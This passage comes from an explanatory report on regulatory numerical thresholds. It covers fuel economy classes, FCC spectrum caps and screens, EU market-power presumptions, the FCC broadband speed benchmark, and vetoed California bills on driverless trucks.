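|---|---|---|
| Cars | 65.8 | 40.2 |
| Light trucks | 45.4 | 26.4 |
| All | 49.3 | 34.9 |

The rule also narrows the light-truck class from model year 2030. A third row of seats will no longer help a vehicle qualify, and off-road vehicles will have to meet all four remaining clearance requirements instead of four out of five. NHTSA expects many crossovers, SUVs and minivans to be reclassified as cars. The Department of Transportation, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Trump administration rolls back fuel economy standards for automakers*, said the change would end the incentive to "add equipment and alter designs for classification purposes".

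Reclassifying crossovers as cars closes much of the SUV loophole, but for now it will save little fuel. Crossovers are among the more fuel-efficient trucks, so NHTSA lowered the truck standard by 14.4% for 2030 to account for their removal from the truck fleet. The car fleet they join must average 40.2 mpg in 2031, less than the previous rule required of trucks.

NHTSA is also ending credit trading between manufacturers, starting with credits earned in model year 2028. By Ito and Sallee's reasoning, this strengthens the case for footprint targets, because companies will lose trading, which equalises their costs better than footprint targets do.

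California and 26 states, counties and cities have sued, and environmental groups have filed separate challenges. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California leads lawsuit challenging Trump’s rollback of fuel economy rules* (2026), their main argument is that the law requires the "maximum feasible" standards, while the new ones require fewer miles per gallon than American vehicles achieved in 2021. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy says the previous rules amounted to an illegal mandate for electric vehicles.

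The EU has also given manufacturers more time. Its target for 2025 to 2029 is 15% below the 2021 level, and in May 2025 Parliament voted to let companies average their emissions over 2025 to 2027 to meet it (Infostart's *Komoly segítséget kapnak az autógyártók az Európai Parlamenttől* (2025)). On 4 November 2026 Parliament's environment committee backed a cut of 87.5% in new cars' emissions by 2035, instead of 100%. The full Parliament was expected to vote in December, and the existing targets remain law until it has voted and reached a deal with the Council (Motor1's *EU Softens 2035 Combustion Engine Ban, Giving Carmakers More Breathing Room* (2026)).

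The committee's text would add a size threshold. According to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure*, an electric car made in the EU would count as 1.4 cars in its manufacturer's average emissions if it were no more than 4.2 metres long. Suppose a company sells 60 petrol cars that emit 120 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre and 40 such electric cars. Its average would fall from 72 grams to about 62. If the electric cars were a centimetre too long, they would lose this credit, but each could still count as 1.2 cars if it met the text's definition of "highly efficient". A manufacturer with a 4.25-metre model would therefore have good reason to shorten it.

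## Spectrum caps and market-share thresholds in telecoms

Mobile phone carriers send calls and data over radio spectrum, the range of frequencies that governments license to users. A carrier with more spectrum in an area can serve more customers there at higher speeds. Because suitable spectrum is scarce, a company that held most of it could keep rivals out. From 1994 through 2002, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, capped the amount of spectrum each carrier could hold. The European Union used a market share of 25% to decide which telephone companies had to open their networks to competitors. Case-by-case tests replaced both thresholds. The FCC could make the change by agency rule, while the EU needed new legislation.

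### The cap on mobile spectrum

In 1994 most Americans had a choice of only two mobile carriers. The FCC was about to license new frequencies for broadband personal communications service (PCS), and it wanted several companies to compete. It ruled that no carrier could hold more than 45 MHz of spectrum in any area, counting PCS, the older cellular service and specialised mobile radio together. The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review* (2002) explains that the agency feared a carrier with too much spectrum could leave capacity unused, shut out efficient competitors and raise prices.

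Even this simple cap needed supporting rules. The licence areas for the three services did not match, so the FCC counted a PCS licence together with another licence only if at least 10% of the people in the PCS area also lived in the other area. It also had to decide when an investor's stake in a carrier was large enough to count. In 1999 it let passive institutional investors own up to 40% of a carrier without counting the carrier's spectrum as theirs. That year it also raised the cap to 55 MHz in rural areas, where few companies were likely to build networks.

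A 1996 law requires the FCC to review its telecoms rules every two years and to repeal or modify any that competition has made unnecessary. The FCC kept the spectrum cap in its first review. In the second, on 8 November 2001, the commissioners voted 3 to 1 to raise it to 55 MHz everywhere and to end it on 1 January 2003.

### Why the FCC judged the cap outdated

By the end of 2000, 91% of Americans lived in a county with at least three mobile carriers and 75% in a county with at least five, counting carriers that served only part of the county. Mobile prices fell 12.3% that year, while overall consumer prices rose 3.4%. The FCC concluded that competition was now protecting customers and that a limit fixed in advance could block deals that would benefit the public. It already had to decide whether each licence transfer served the public interest, so it could consider competition as part of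 that review.

Some of the FCC's evidence supported keeping the spectrum cap. More than half of rural counties had no more than two carriers. In cities, companies were already using most of the suitable spectrum, so a newcomer would have struggled to get any. The FCC accepted that this was a significant barrier to entry, but it expected to release more spectrum at about the time the cap ended.

The cap restricted very few carriers. In the 50 largest metropolitan areas, the FCC found only four cases of a carrier at the limit. Each area had four or five licensed nationwide carriers, for a total of 240 when each carrier is counted once per area, so fewer than 2% had reached the cap. *FCC Loosens Spectrum Cap* (Nobel, 2001) reported that Verizon Wireless, AT&T Wireless and VoiceStream "hug the cap" in several markets. Both accounts can be true if some of those markets were outside the 50 largest,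 but neither is evidence of much bunching near the cap.

The Commission's majority used the finding to argue that the cap could safely stay for another year while the agency prepared guidelines. Michael Copps, the commissioner who voted against repeal, used it to argue that there was no need to abolish the cap. Copps (2001), in *Press Statement of Commissioner Michael J. Copps*, called the majority's approach "Ready, Fire, Aim". If some carriers ran short of spectrum, he argued, the FCC could grant waivers or raise the limit. He added that Congress had told the agency to promote simple rules and certainty as well as competition. He believed the real purpose of repeal was to permit mergers, and that the delay until 2003 would only give companies time to prepare them. Nancy Victory, who ran the Commerce Department's telecoms agency under the Bush administration, called for complete and immediate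 repeal.

Copps was right about mergers. The United States had six nationwide mobile carriers in 2001 and has three now. But the end of the cap cannot be the only cause, because federal authorities could still have opposed each merger. It is also not clear that the mergers raised prices, since mobile service became 3.6% cheaper in the year to March 2026.

### From a cap to a screen

In 2001 the FCC said it did not intend its new guidelines to bring back a bright-line rule. It did adopt another numerical threshold, the spectrum screen, but this one triggers a review instead of a ban. FCC staff examine competition more closely in local markets where a company buying licences would end up with about a third or more of the spectrum suitable and available for mobile service.

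The FCC's *Applications of AT&T Mobility II LLC and EchoStar Corporation* (2026) puts the current total at 1,123 MHz and the trigger at 385 MHz, slightly more than a third. When new frequencies become available, the FCC adds them to the total and the trigger rises. In Alaska, Hawaii and the US territories, carriers cannot use two bands that the FCC auctioned in the early 2020s, so the total is 743 MHz and the trigger is 250 MHz.

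The next increase may come from the 160 MHz that the FCC will begin auctioning on 27 April 2027 (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Sets Upper C-band Auction Schedule*). If the agency adds all of it, the total will be 1,283 MHz and the trigger about 430 to 440 MHz. The change may be some years away, because carriers should be able to use the new band in large markets in late 2030.

Setting the trigger at one-third of the total spectrum largely solves the problem of drift, because the FCC did not need a new rule each time the industry grew. AT&T can now hold up to 405 MHz in a single market, nine times the 1994 cap. But three carriers can divide nearly all the spectrum among themselves without setting off the trigger.

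The FCC applies a similar test to frequencies below 1 gigahertz (GHz), which travel further and pass through walls more easily. Carriers have 204 MHz of this low-band spectrum, and the test's threshold is 68 MHz, or one third. If a buyer already has that much in a market, the benefits of the purchase must clearly outweigh the harms.

Mergers that combine customers as well as licences face another test, based on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). This measure of market concentration is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares:

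HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Suppose four carriers have 35%, 35%, 25% and 5% of the customers. The HHI is 1,225 + 1,225 + 625 + 25, or 3,100. If one of the two largest buys the smallest, the HHI rises by 350 to 3,450. The screen flags a market if a deal raises the HHI by at least 250, or by at least 100 to a level above 2,800, so it would flag this one on both counts.

### AT&T's purchase of EchoStar's licences

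In September 2025 AT&T asked the FCC for permission to buy licences from EchoStar, a satellite television company that had been building a fourth national mobile network. The licences covered about 99% of the population, and the price was about $23 billion. Because AT&T was not acquiring any customers, the FCC skipped the HHI test and applied only the two spectrum tests.

| Spectrum counted | Trigger | AT&T's largest holding in any market after the deal | Markets flagged, out of 720 | Share of US population |
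|---|---|---|---|---|
| All suitable bands | 385 MHz | 405 MHz | 10 | Under 1% |
| Below 1 GHz | 68 MHz | 110 MHz | 354 | About 65% |

AT&T had told the FCC that it would exceed the first trigger in parts of only four markets, but the agency's staff found ten.

The staff then found that in all ten markets above the 385 MHz trigger, AT&T's rivals Verizon and T-Mobile both had plenty of spectrum, wide 4G coverage and significant market shares, and at least one of them had begun to offer 5G. The staff concluded that AT&T's extra spectrum was highly unlikely to stop either company from expanding.

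The low-band test flagged far more markets, 354 in all, and the evidence there was a little weaker. Both rivals had substantial low-band holdings in every one of these markets but significant market shares in only 317. The staff had no usable market-share figures for five of the others, which apparently leaves 32 where at least one rival lacked a significant share. The staff approved the deal in those markets too. AT&T already had a third of the low-band spectrum in 29 of the 354 markets, so the stricter test applied there. AT&T argued that the focus on low-band spectrum was out of date.

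Critics of the deal were more concerned about losing a fourth network. The staff replied that EchoStar had only 1.2% of mobile connections nationwide and mostly resold service on other companies' networks. They approved the purchase on 12 May 2026 and wrote that the screens are "not a hard cap".

If the triggers had been hard caps, AT&T could have bought nearly everything that the first test covered. But a hard cap on low-band spectrum would have blocked or reduced the purchase in markets with about two-thirds of the population. How much the screen protects competition therefore depends on how strictly officials review purchases.

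AT&T did face one hard limit, a rule from the FCC's 3.45 GHz auction that barred any company from holding more than 40 MHz of the band in an area for four years. AT&T asked for a waiver, but the limit expired on 4 January 2026, before the staff had decided. After the deal, AT&T could have as much as 100 MHz, the entire band, in some places. An expiry date spares an agency from repealing a rule, but this one also ended the limit just as a company wanted to exceed it.

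### Speed, predictability and cost

In the year to August 2001, under the cap, the FCC decided on transfers of about 1,305 licences, most of them within 90 days. The EchoStar decision, made under case-by-case review, took nearly eight months. The two are not directly comparable, because the EchoStar deal was exceptionally large and AT&T also wanted extra time to build its network. But the FCC expected case-by-case review to require more detailed applications, and it warned that small companies would find these hardest to afford.

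The reasoning has also become harder to predict. Fierce Network's *T-Mobile's UScellular acquisition gets FCC nod* reports that staff approved T-Mobile's purchase of UScellular, a regional carrier, in a 124-page order without a vote by the commissioners. Communications Daily's *T-Mobile/UScellular Opponents Seek Full Commission Review of Approval Order* (2025) reports that opponents asked the full Commission to review the order, objecting that staff had invented a "competitive constraint" from cable companies that resell mobile service. Under the FCC's rules, staff may not decide new policy questions on their own.

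Fierce Network also quotes the analyst Blair Levin, who told investors to treat the chairman's views as the likely guide to outcomes. Its report links the approval to T-Mobile's decision to drop its diversity programmes. The 1994 cap would not have prevented such bargaining, since the FCC also had to judge the public interest while it was in force. But the cap gave companies and their opponents one clear figure to argue from.

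Opponents object more broadly that reviewing deals one at a time misses their combined effect. The FCC considers only the markets involved in each deal. In May 2026 it let Verizon buy spectrum covering about 8% of the population from Array, the company that UScellular became after selling its mobile business. The agency reasoned that rivals had enough spectrum and that it would soon auction more, according to *FCC Approves Verizon's $1 Billion Spectrum Purchase From Array* (Neenan, 2026). The FCC refused the Rural Wireless Association's requests to make Verizon sell some of the licences and sign roaming agreements with small carriers.

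In June the association and two consumer groups asked the commissioners to review the decision. Broadband Breakfast's *Rural Carriers, Consumer Groups Want Verizon-Array Spectrum Deal Reviewed* (2026) quotes their description of a "structural shift" caused by several deals together. The FCC had not acted on the association's earlier requests for review. Small carriers bear much of the burden of this system because they must gather evidence and argue against each deal separately.

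The screen was back in use in September, when AT&T applied to lease more 3.45 GHz spectrum in 25 markets from N Squared, which was not offering any service with it. *AT&T Looking to Lease More 3.45 GHz Spectrum* (Neenan, 2026) reports that AT&T would exceed the FCC's limits in some of those markets. AT&T argues that the lease would remove no competitor and would help it compete with Verizon and T-Mobile. Case-by-case review works best for deals like this, since a hard cap would have left the frequencies idle until somebody else wanted them.

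### Europe's 25% presumption

The EU opened its national telephone monopolies to competition from 1998. A new telephone company was of little use to customers unless they could call people on the old monopoly's network, so the law had to ensure that networks connected. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 97/33/EC* (1997) placed the heaviest duties on companies with "significant market power", which it presumed a company had if it held more than 25% of a particular telecoms market in its area.

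Operators of the main fixed networks above that threshold had to meet all reasonable requests for access, treat competitors no worse than their own subsidiaries, publish a standard offer and keep separate accounts. They also had to show that their charges reflected their costs.

A national regulator could depart from the presumption by deciding that a company with a market share above 25% lacked market power, or that a smaller one had it, after considering matters such as its financial resources and its control over access to customers. The European threshold resembled the American screen in this respect, but the two differed in what happened if officials made no such judgment. If officials took no position in an American review, the deal was not approved, whereas a European regulator that accepted the presumption brought a whole set of duties into force.

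de Streel (2003), in *The New Concept of 'Significant Market Power' in Electronic Communications*, explains how rigid the system was. The directives defined four markets in advance, largely by technology: fixed telephony, mobile telephony, leased lines and interconnection. A regulator who found market power had to impose every duty that the directives attached to it and could not choose the most suitable ones. A market share is also a crude proxy for power. If three equally strong mobile carriers compete hard for customers, each has 33%, but none may be able to raise prices.

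### Dominance, market by market

Four directives adopted in 2002 replaced the 25% presumption with dominance, a concept from competition law. A company is dominant if it can act largely independently of its competitors and customers. Under the Commission's 2002 guidelines, concerns usually begin above a 40% market share, and a share above 50% is strong evidence of dominance. A company with no more than 25% is unlikely to be dominant on its own, so the old threshold became close to a safe harbour for small companies.

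De Streel gives four reasons for the change. Regulators could fit their decisions to economic conditions, and companies could rely on more than 40 years of competition cases. Decisions would become more alike across the EU, partly because the Commission would supervise them. Regulation would end in each market as competition developed. An official text on EU Monitor describes the earlier approach as "more mechanistic".

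The procedure has three steps:

1. **Choosing the markets.** The Commission recommends a list of markets that may need regulation, and each national regulator adapts it to local conditions.
2. **Looking for dominance.** The regulator analyses each market and decides whether any company is dominant in it.
3. **Setting duties.** If no company is dominant, the regulator must withdraw any existing duties. Otherwise it chooses proportionate ones, from publishing information up to price control.

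A market belongs on the Commission's list only if it meets three criteria. High barriers must keep new companies out for a long time, competition must be unlikely to develop behind those barriers, and competition law alone must be too weak or slow to deal with the problem. The Commission can veto a regulator's definition of a market or its finding on dominance.

Assessing market power case by case fits the facts better than a fixed share, but companies can find it hard to predict how a regulator will define their market. Suppose a former monopoly supplies 400,000 of the 500,000 broadband connections over telephone lines, while another 500,000 homes use cable. Its share is 80% if the regulator treats telephone lines as a separate market, but 40% if the regulator includes cable because customers regard it as a substitute. The old directives settled most questions of market definition in advance.

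De Streel warned that the reform might extend regulation, although its supporters expected the opposite. The first list, in 2003, had 18 markets, and he expected more regulation of mobile services in particular. The Commission later cut the list to seven markets in 2007, four in 2014 and two in 2020. The remaining two are wholesale access to local fixed networks and wholesale dedicated lines for businesses. A national regulator can still regulate other markets that meet the three criteria. The 25% rule had no comparable mechanism for phasing out regulation, since a former monopoly could face strong competition and still keep more than a quarter of its market for decades.

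### The Digital Networks Act proposal

On 21 January 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Networks Act, which would replace much of EU telecoms law. It would be a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, instead of a directive that each country writes into its own law (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Parliament and the Council would have to agree to it.

Some in the industry had wanted the EU to stop regulating dominant companies in advance and to rely on competition law plus access rules that apply equally to all networks. But the Commission's proposal keeps both the market-power system and the three-criteria test, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for a Regulation for the Digital Networks Act* (2026). The International Bar Association's *The Digital Network Act proposal* finds that the Commission's text even softens the emphasis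 on deregulating access that had dominated the earlier debate.

The main changes concern what happens after a regulator finds dominance. According to Oxera's *Decoding the Digital Networks Act*, an analysis by an economics consultancy, regulators would have to consider remedies in a fixed order:

1. Transparency and equal treatment.
2. Access to physical infrastructure, such as the ducts that carry cables.
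3. A standard "harmonised access product", which the Commission would specify for the whole EU.
4. Access to other parts of the network.
5. Separate accounts and price controls.

A regulator would have to justify each move down the list, and the Commission would gain more power to veto the regulator's choice. Oxera supports the preference for light remedies but sees a gap in the proposal. As rival fibre networks appear, a dominant company may use loyalty discounts to keep customers away from them, and controls on excessive prices do not address these discounts.

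Oxera also asks for clearer guidance on how regulators should treat rival networks. Regulators often focus on the number of networks in an area, which is easy to count, but a second network may be too small to restrain the first. The count would then be a new proxy with some of the weaknesses of the 25% share.

The standard access product would restore some of the uniformity that the EU gave up in 2002. A company that buys access in several countries would know what to expect in each. But if the product differs from what rival networks offer, customers may find it harder to switch to those networks. The Commission could also use its veto to favour the standard product over a remedy a national regulator designed for local conditions.

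## The US benchmark speed for broadband

The speed at which the FCC counts an internet connection as advanced changes only when the commissioners vote to change it, unlike the agency's spectrum screen, which rises whenever carriers gain new frequencies. Section 706 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 requires the FCC to report on whether companies are deploying "advanced telecommunications capability" to all Americans in a reasonable and timely fashion. Congress originally required the report "regularly" and made it annual in 2008. If the FCC finds that deployment falls short of that standard, it must act immediately to speed it up by removing barriers to investment and promoting competition.

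The Act defines advanced service as service that lets people send and receive high-quality voice, data, graphics and video. It does not mention a speed, so the FCC has to choose one as a proxy. The FCC writes this benchmark as a download speed and an upload speed in megabits per second (Mbps), so 25/3 means 25 Mbps for downloads and 3 Mbps for uploads.

### Three increases in 25 years

The FCC's first report, in 1999, set the benchmark at 200 kilobits per second (0.2 Mbps) in each direction. That was fast enough to load web pages as quickly as a reader turns the pages of a book. The agency has raised the benchmark three times since.

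| Year | Benchmark (Mbps) | Years since last change | Implied yearly growth in download speed | Americans without it | Later reports that kept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 0.2/0.2 | – | – | No comparable count | 4 |
| 2010 | 4/1 | 11 | 31% | 14 to 24 million | 2 |
| 2015 | 25/3 | 5 | 44% | 55 million (17%) | 5 |
| 2024 | 100/20 | 9 | 17% | 24 million (7%) | 1 |

Twelve of the 15 reports after the first left the benchmark unchanged. The FCC considered raising it in some of those years, including 2016 and 2021, but decided against it. Despite its annual duty, the agency published no report in 2013, 2014, 2017, 2022, 2023 or 2025. The latest report was due within 180 days of the notice opening the inquiry, according to an FCC summary of the plan for that inquiry. The notice came out on 8 August 2025 and the report on 14 August 2026, about six months late.

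Each increase in the benchmark greatly raised the number of people counted as unserved. In 2012 the FCC counted about 19 million people without 4/1 service, and in 2015 it counted 55 million without 25/3. In 2021 it counted fewer than 14.5 million without 25/3, and in 2024 it counted 24 million without 100/20. These differences only approximate the effect of the higher benchmarks, because the counts are for different dates and the 2024 report used more precise maps.

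All three increases passed by 3 votes to 2, with Democrats in the majority and both Republicans dissenting. Techstrong IT, a technology news site, describes a pattern of Republican-led commissions leaving the benchmark unchanged and Democratic ones raising it, though commissions with Democratic majorities also kept the existing number in 2011, 2012 and 2016.

### How the FCC chose 100 and 20

In 2010 the FCC reasoned that a household needed 4 Mbps to stream video and have some capacity left for email and browsing. By 2015 it was considering several people using one connection at once, what companies offered and what customers bought. Its *2024 Section 706 Report* (2024) used the same kinds of evidence and added the speeds that government programmes already required.

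- **Government programmes.** In 2021 Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which gives states $42.45 billion for new networks. The networks must offer at least 100/20, and the law treats places with slower service as underserved.
- **Purchases.** In December 2022, nearly 79% of residential subscriptions had download speeds of at least 100 Mbps. The median was 300 Mbps.
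- **Uses.** A single high-resolution video stream can take 25 Mbps, the whole of the old benchmark. A 100-gigabyte game takes about nine hours to download at that speed. An association of school technology staff recommended upload speeds of 12 Mbps per student.
- **Offers.** About 93% of Americans could buy a fixed connection with downloads of at least 100 Mbps. Charter, a large cable company, advertised nothing slower than 300.

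More than 90% of the population had been able to get 100 Mbps downloads since 2018, but the FCC kept its 25/3 Mbps benchmark in that year's report and the three that followed.

Brendan Carr, one of the dissenters in 2024, replied that few people had bought 100/20 service, with shares ranging from 2% to 38% depending on the technology. Ajit Pai had made a similar objection in 2015, when most people who could buy 25 Mbps service chose something slower. Carr's figures and the FCC's 79% are both correct, because only his count required the 20 Mbps upload speed. Many customers had fast downloads but slow uploads, so the upload speed was the harder part of the new benchmark to meet. The FCC relied heavily on Congress's choice for BEAD in setting that speed, and gave the same reason for refusing requests for 100 Mbps in both directions.

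Carr also thought it a mistake to borrow the number from BEAD. Subsidised networks have to last for decades, so it makes sense to build them faster than people need now, whereas section 706 concerns the present. His point about BEAD is fair, but it does not address the evidence on what people were using. He proposed identifying the applications consumers want and then working out the speed those applications need, which the report did attempt. He thought the result unconvincing, partly because 25/3 could still carry a video call or a high-resolution film.

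The FCC's decision to leave out satellite service affected the count of unserved people more than the speed benchmark did. The agency cited satellite's few subscribers and limited capacity. Carr pointed out that, according to company filings, satellite service at 100/20 was available to 16% of locations in December 2022 and 99.6% six months later. If the FCC had used the newer filings and counted satellites, almost nobody would have been unserved at 100/20.

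### Who gains from a high or a low number

Fibre companies gain from a high benchmark because their networks can meet almost any figure. The Fiber Broadband Association wants a gigabit (1,000 Mbps) in both directions, and in June 2026 it told the FCC that artificial intelligence made a new definition necessary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FBA Urges FCC to Set Higher Broadband Speeds as AI Expands* (2026). Satellite and wireless companies prefer a lower benchmark. An increase can also hurt any existing provider whose customers then count as underserved, because a rival may get public money to build in its area. Carr calls this wasteful "overbuilding", but residents there may see it as their only chance of a better connection.

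The benchmark also affects how successful the government appears. TechFreedom, a think tank, complained that a higher benchmark would "instantly widen the digital divide". The FCC replied that raising it would reveal a gap the old figure had hidden.

A negative finding may also strengthen the FCC's legal position. In January 2015 the agency raised the benchmark to 25/3 and concluded that deployment was too slow. The next month it cited section 706 when it overrode laws in Tennessee and North Carolina that limited city-owned broadband networks. A federal appeals court reversed that decision in 2016. In 2017 a Republican-led commission decided that section 706 encourages action but grants no power of its own.

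The same dispute returned in 2024, just before the commission voted on regulating broadband providers under Title II, the part of communications law written for telephone companies. Carr argued in his dissent that the majority thought "a failing grade will give the agency more power". The commission adopted the rules that April, and an appeals court struck them down in January 2025. Telecompetitor's *Industry Groups Applaud FCC Broadband Speed Definition* reports that trade associations welcomed the 100/20 figure, but few, if any, commented on the finding that deployment was too slow.

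Less public money depends directly on the benchmark than its prominence suggests. Congress wrote 100/20 into the BEAD law, and the FCC sets speeds for its own subsidies separately. One of those subsidies offers rural carriers nearly $20 billion over 15 years for service of at least 100/20, according to an FCC notice of May 2026. These programmes used 100/20 before the FCC made it the benchmark. But at least two states, Minnesota and West Virginia, have tied the speed for one of their own programmes to the benchmark, so it changes whenever the FCC changes the benchmark. Georgia and Oregon still had programmes that used 25/3 in 2024.

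### How fast the speeds people bought were growing

From 1999 to 2024 the download benchmark rose 500-fold, an average of 28% a year (500^(1/25) = 1.28). Almost all of that growth came in three jumps. How far the benchmark fell behind between jumps depends on how quickly customers were moving to faster service.

The 2024 report gives the median speed people bought for 2022 only, but its other figures put an upper bound on how fast the median grew. In December 2018, 57.4 million households had download speeds of at least 100 Mbps. In December 2022, 89.4 million did, about 79% of residential subscriptions, which puts the total at about 113 million. The total was probably lower in 2018, so the 57.4 million were more than half of it, and the median plan was at least 100 Mbps. The median in 2022 was 300 Mbps, so it at most tripled in four years, or grew no more than 32% a year.

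The report also cites measurements of household data use by OpenVault, a broadband analytics company.

| Measure | Period | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Download benchmark | 2015–2024 | 17% |
| Median download speed bought | 2018–2022 | At most 32% |
| Total data used per household | 2019–2023 | 17% |
| Upload benchmark | 2015–2024 | 23% |
| Data uploaded per household | 2019–2023 | 20% |

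The 2024 increase roughly matched the growth in household data use. The close match is partly luck, because data volume is not the same as speed and the pandemic raised data use. The problem was that the benchmark had stayed the same for nine years. When data use grows 17% a year, a fixed benchmark loses half its value relative to use in about four and a half years. By that measure, 25 Mbps in 2015 was equivalent to about 64 Mbps in 2021, when the FCC decided that 25 was still enough. In December 2022, the median customer was buying a speed 12 times the benchmark.

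Section 706 requires the FCC to make a finding every year but, unlike the EU's carbon levy, gives it no formula for updating the benchmark. (California's AI law, SB 53, likewise requires a yearly review of its definitions.) The Digital Harbor Foundation suggested an index of household needs modelled on the consumer price index, but the FCC said in 2024 that it did not have enough data to calculate one. The FCC also cited a GAO recommendation that it explain its choice of benchmark more consistently, and promised to examine the evidence in a similar way in future.

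### The 2026 report and the end of the gigabit goal

Along with the new benchmark, the FCC adopted a long-term goal of 1,000/500 Mbps in 2024, a speed that fewer than half of households could get. The goal had no deadline and no legal effect, since the FCC did not use it to judge deployment. The FCC meant it to discourage other policymakers, such as the states still using 25/3, from setting their standards too low.

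Carr became chairman in January 2025, and that August the commissioners voted unanimously to begin a new inquiry. In its *Nineteenth Section 706 Report Notice of Inquiry* (2025), the FCC asked whether to keep the 100/20 benchmark and proposed abolishing the gigabit goal without a replacement. It argued that section 706 does not mention long-term goals, that nobody can predict technology or consumer preferences so far ahead, and that the goal was unfair to satellite and fixed wireless services, which could not reach it. POTs and PANs' *The 2026 FCC Broadband Report* (2026), a post on a telecoms consultant's blog, says that internet providers other than fibre companies hated the goal, although cable companies were on course to largely meet it.

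The 2026 report kept 100/20 and repealed the goal, 29 months after the FCC had adopted it. The repeal removed no obligation from any company. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, concurred with the report but objected to the repeal. In her *Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez* (2026), she argued that technological neutrality means holding every technology to the same standard rather than lowering the standard until all of them pass. She added that more than 85% of the winners in one FCC subsidy auction had already committed to gigabit service.

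The report also reversed the 2024 finding and declared deployment reasonable and timely, partly because access had improved. The FCC (2026) announced that 96.9% of Americans could get 100/20 service without a satellite, and that the number who could not had fallen by about 43% in two years. About 10.6 million people still could not, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Pleased With Pace of Broadband Deployments*.

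The result also changed because the FCC read the law differently. In 2024 it stressed the words "all Americans" and judged deployment a failure while 7% lacked access. In 2026 it stressed the words "is being deployed" and asked whether companies were making good progress, as it had from 2018 to 2021. In its 2025 notice, the FCC justified this reading with the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, which requires courts to apply the best reading of a statute. That decision also ended the deference to agencies that EPA had relied on for its Tailoring Rule. Under the 2024 reading, 96.9% access would still have counted as a failure, so the new reading let the commissioners reverse the result without changing the benchmark.

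The 2026 report also dropped affordability, which the FCC had examined in 2024. Gomez wanted to include both cost and the performance customers get. She noted that fewer than half of satellite users experienced 100/20 speeds in 2025, although companies' filings showed such service available to 99.7% of the population. Fixed connections also fall short, but by a smaller margin. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) reports that 73.3% of users reached 100/20 in Connecticut, the best-performing state in speed tests from late 2025. Some of the others had probably bought slower plans, so the tests do not prove the companies' filings wrong, but they do show that a benchmark for what people can buy reveals little about the speeds they have at home.

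## Vetoed limits on driverless truck weight and data centre power

The FCC's commissioners can change the broadband benchmark by a vote, but state legislators usually need the governor's agreement to write a size threshold into law. From 2023 to 2026, the governors of California, Maine and Vermont vetoed four bills with such thresholds. Two would have required a person on board heavy driverless trucks, and two would have restricted data centres that draw 20 megawatts or more.

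### How a governor's veto works

Once both chambers have passed a bill, the governor has a limited time to sign or veto it. Maine's governor has ten days after receiving it (Bloomberg Government's *Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026)). California's governor had until the end of September 2026 to act on bills from the session that had just ended, and Streetsblog California's *Legislative Update* (2026) notes that any bill he left alone would become law. A president's pocket veto, by contrast, kills a bill through inaction, as happened to the orphan drug amendments in 1990.

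A governor who vetoes a bill returns it with a message giving the reasons. The message is a public justification, and the governor may leave some reasons out, but legislators can often learn from it what they would have to change.

Legislators can override a veto by voting for the bill again. Most states require a two-thirds majority in each chamber, while a few require three-fifths or a simple majority. In a two-thirds state, a governor needs the support of just over a third of one chamber to sustain a veto. When Maine's House voted on its data centre bill, 137 members took part, so an override needed 92 votes and 46 opponents could have blocked it.

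Veto overrides are rare in many states. California legislators last overrode a governor's veto around 1980, although bills there often pass with well over two-thirds of the vote. In early 2026 they considered reviving a vetoed bill on the employment status of truck drivers at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach but let the veto stand, according to Land Line's *California truck driver bill put to rest* (2026).

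Vermont's legislators overrode several vetoes in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats and their allies held more than two-thirds of the House. They lost their two-thirds majority in the 2024 elections. In *Governor Scott's misguided data-center veto*, the Democratic legislator Kathleen James counts 62 bills that Governor Phil Scott, a Republican, has vetoed in ten years.

### Two bills on driverless trucks

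In 2012 California's legislature authorized the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to regulate driverless vehicles. The department's 2018 rules let companies test and operate them without a driver but excluded heavy vehicles. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) traces the history of this exclusion, which applied to vehicles with a weight rating of 10,001 pounds or more. Federal safety rules use the same figure to define a commercial motor vehicle.

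Assembly Bill (AB) 316 of 2023 would have required a human on board heavy autonomous vehicles. The bill would have had little immediate effect because the DMV did not allow these vehicles on the road at all. But the department was preparing to lift its ban, and under the bill it could have admitted heavy autonomous trucks only with a person in the cab. Only new legislation could have removed that condition.

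The Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, backed the bill. More than 90% of California's legislators voted for it, according to the Teamsters (2024). But Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 22 September 2023, and the legislature did not override the veto.

In his veto message, Newsom (2023) called the bill unnecessary because the DMV already had enough authority. The department consulted the highway patrol and federal regulators, could suspend or revoke a company's permit, and expected to publish draft rules within months. Newsom added that the DMV would keep its rules up to date as the technology evolved. He also told the state's labour agency to run a consultation the following year on how to soften the effect of driverless trucks on jobs.

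Ten days after the veto, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian 20 feet in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The DMV took away Cruise's permit. That decision supported Newsom's point that the department could act, but the accident also strengthened the unions' argument that the technology was not ready for larger vehicles.

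Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, who had written the first bill, introduced AB 2286 in 2024. It covered vehicles rated at 10,001 pounds or more and required a human safety operator to be physically present. Like AB 316, it also required the DMV to report on safety and jobs, this time by 2030 or five years after testing began, whichever was later (CARB's *Assembly Bill 2286 (Aguiar-Curry, Cecilia), Autonomous Vehicles (Vetoed)* (2024)). The report would have had to recommend whether to remove, modify or keep the operator requirement, according to Transport Topics' *California Passes Similar AV Legislation Vetoed Last Year*. It could have shown legislators when the vehicles no longer needed an operator, but they would still have had to act on the advice.

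Newsom vetoed the second bill on 27 September 2024. Newsom (2024) wrote that 35 jurisdictions, including Arizona and Texas, had authorised tests of heavy driverless vehicles and that California was the only state actively prohibiting them. By then the DMV had published its draft rules, which he described as the most comprehensive standards in the country. He also said his office had offered several rounds of amendments, but the bill's supporters had not accepted them.

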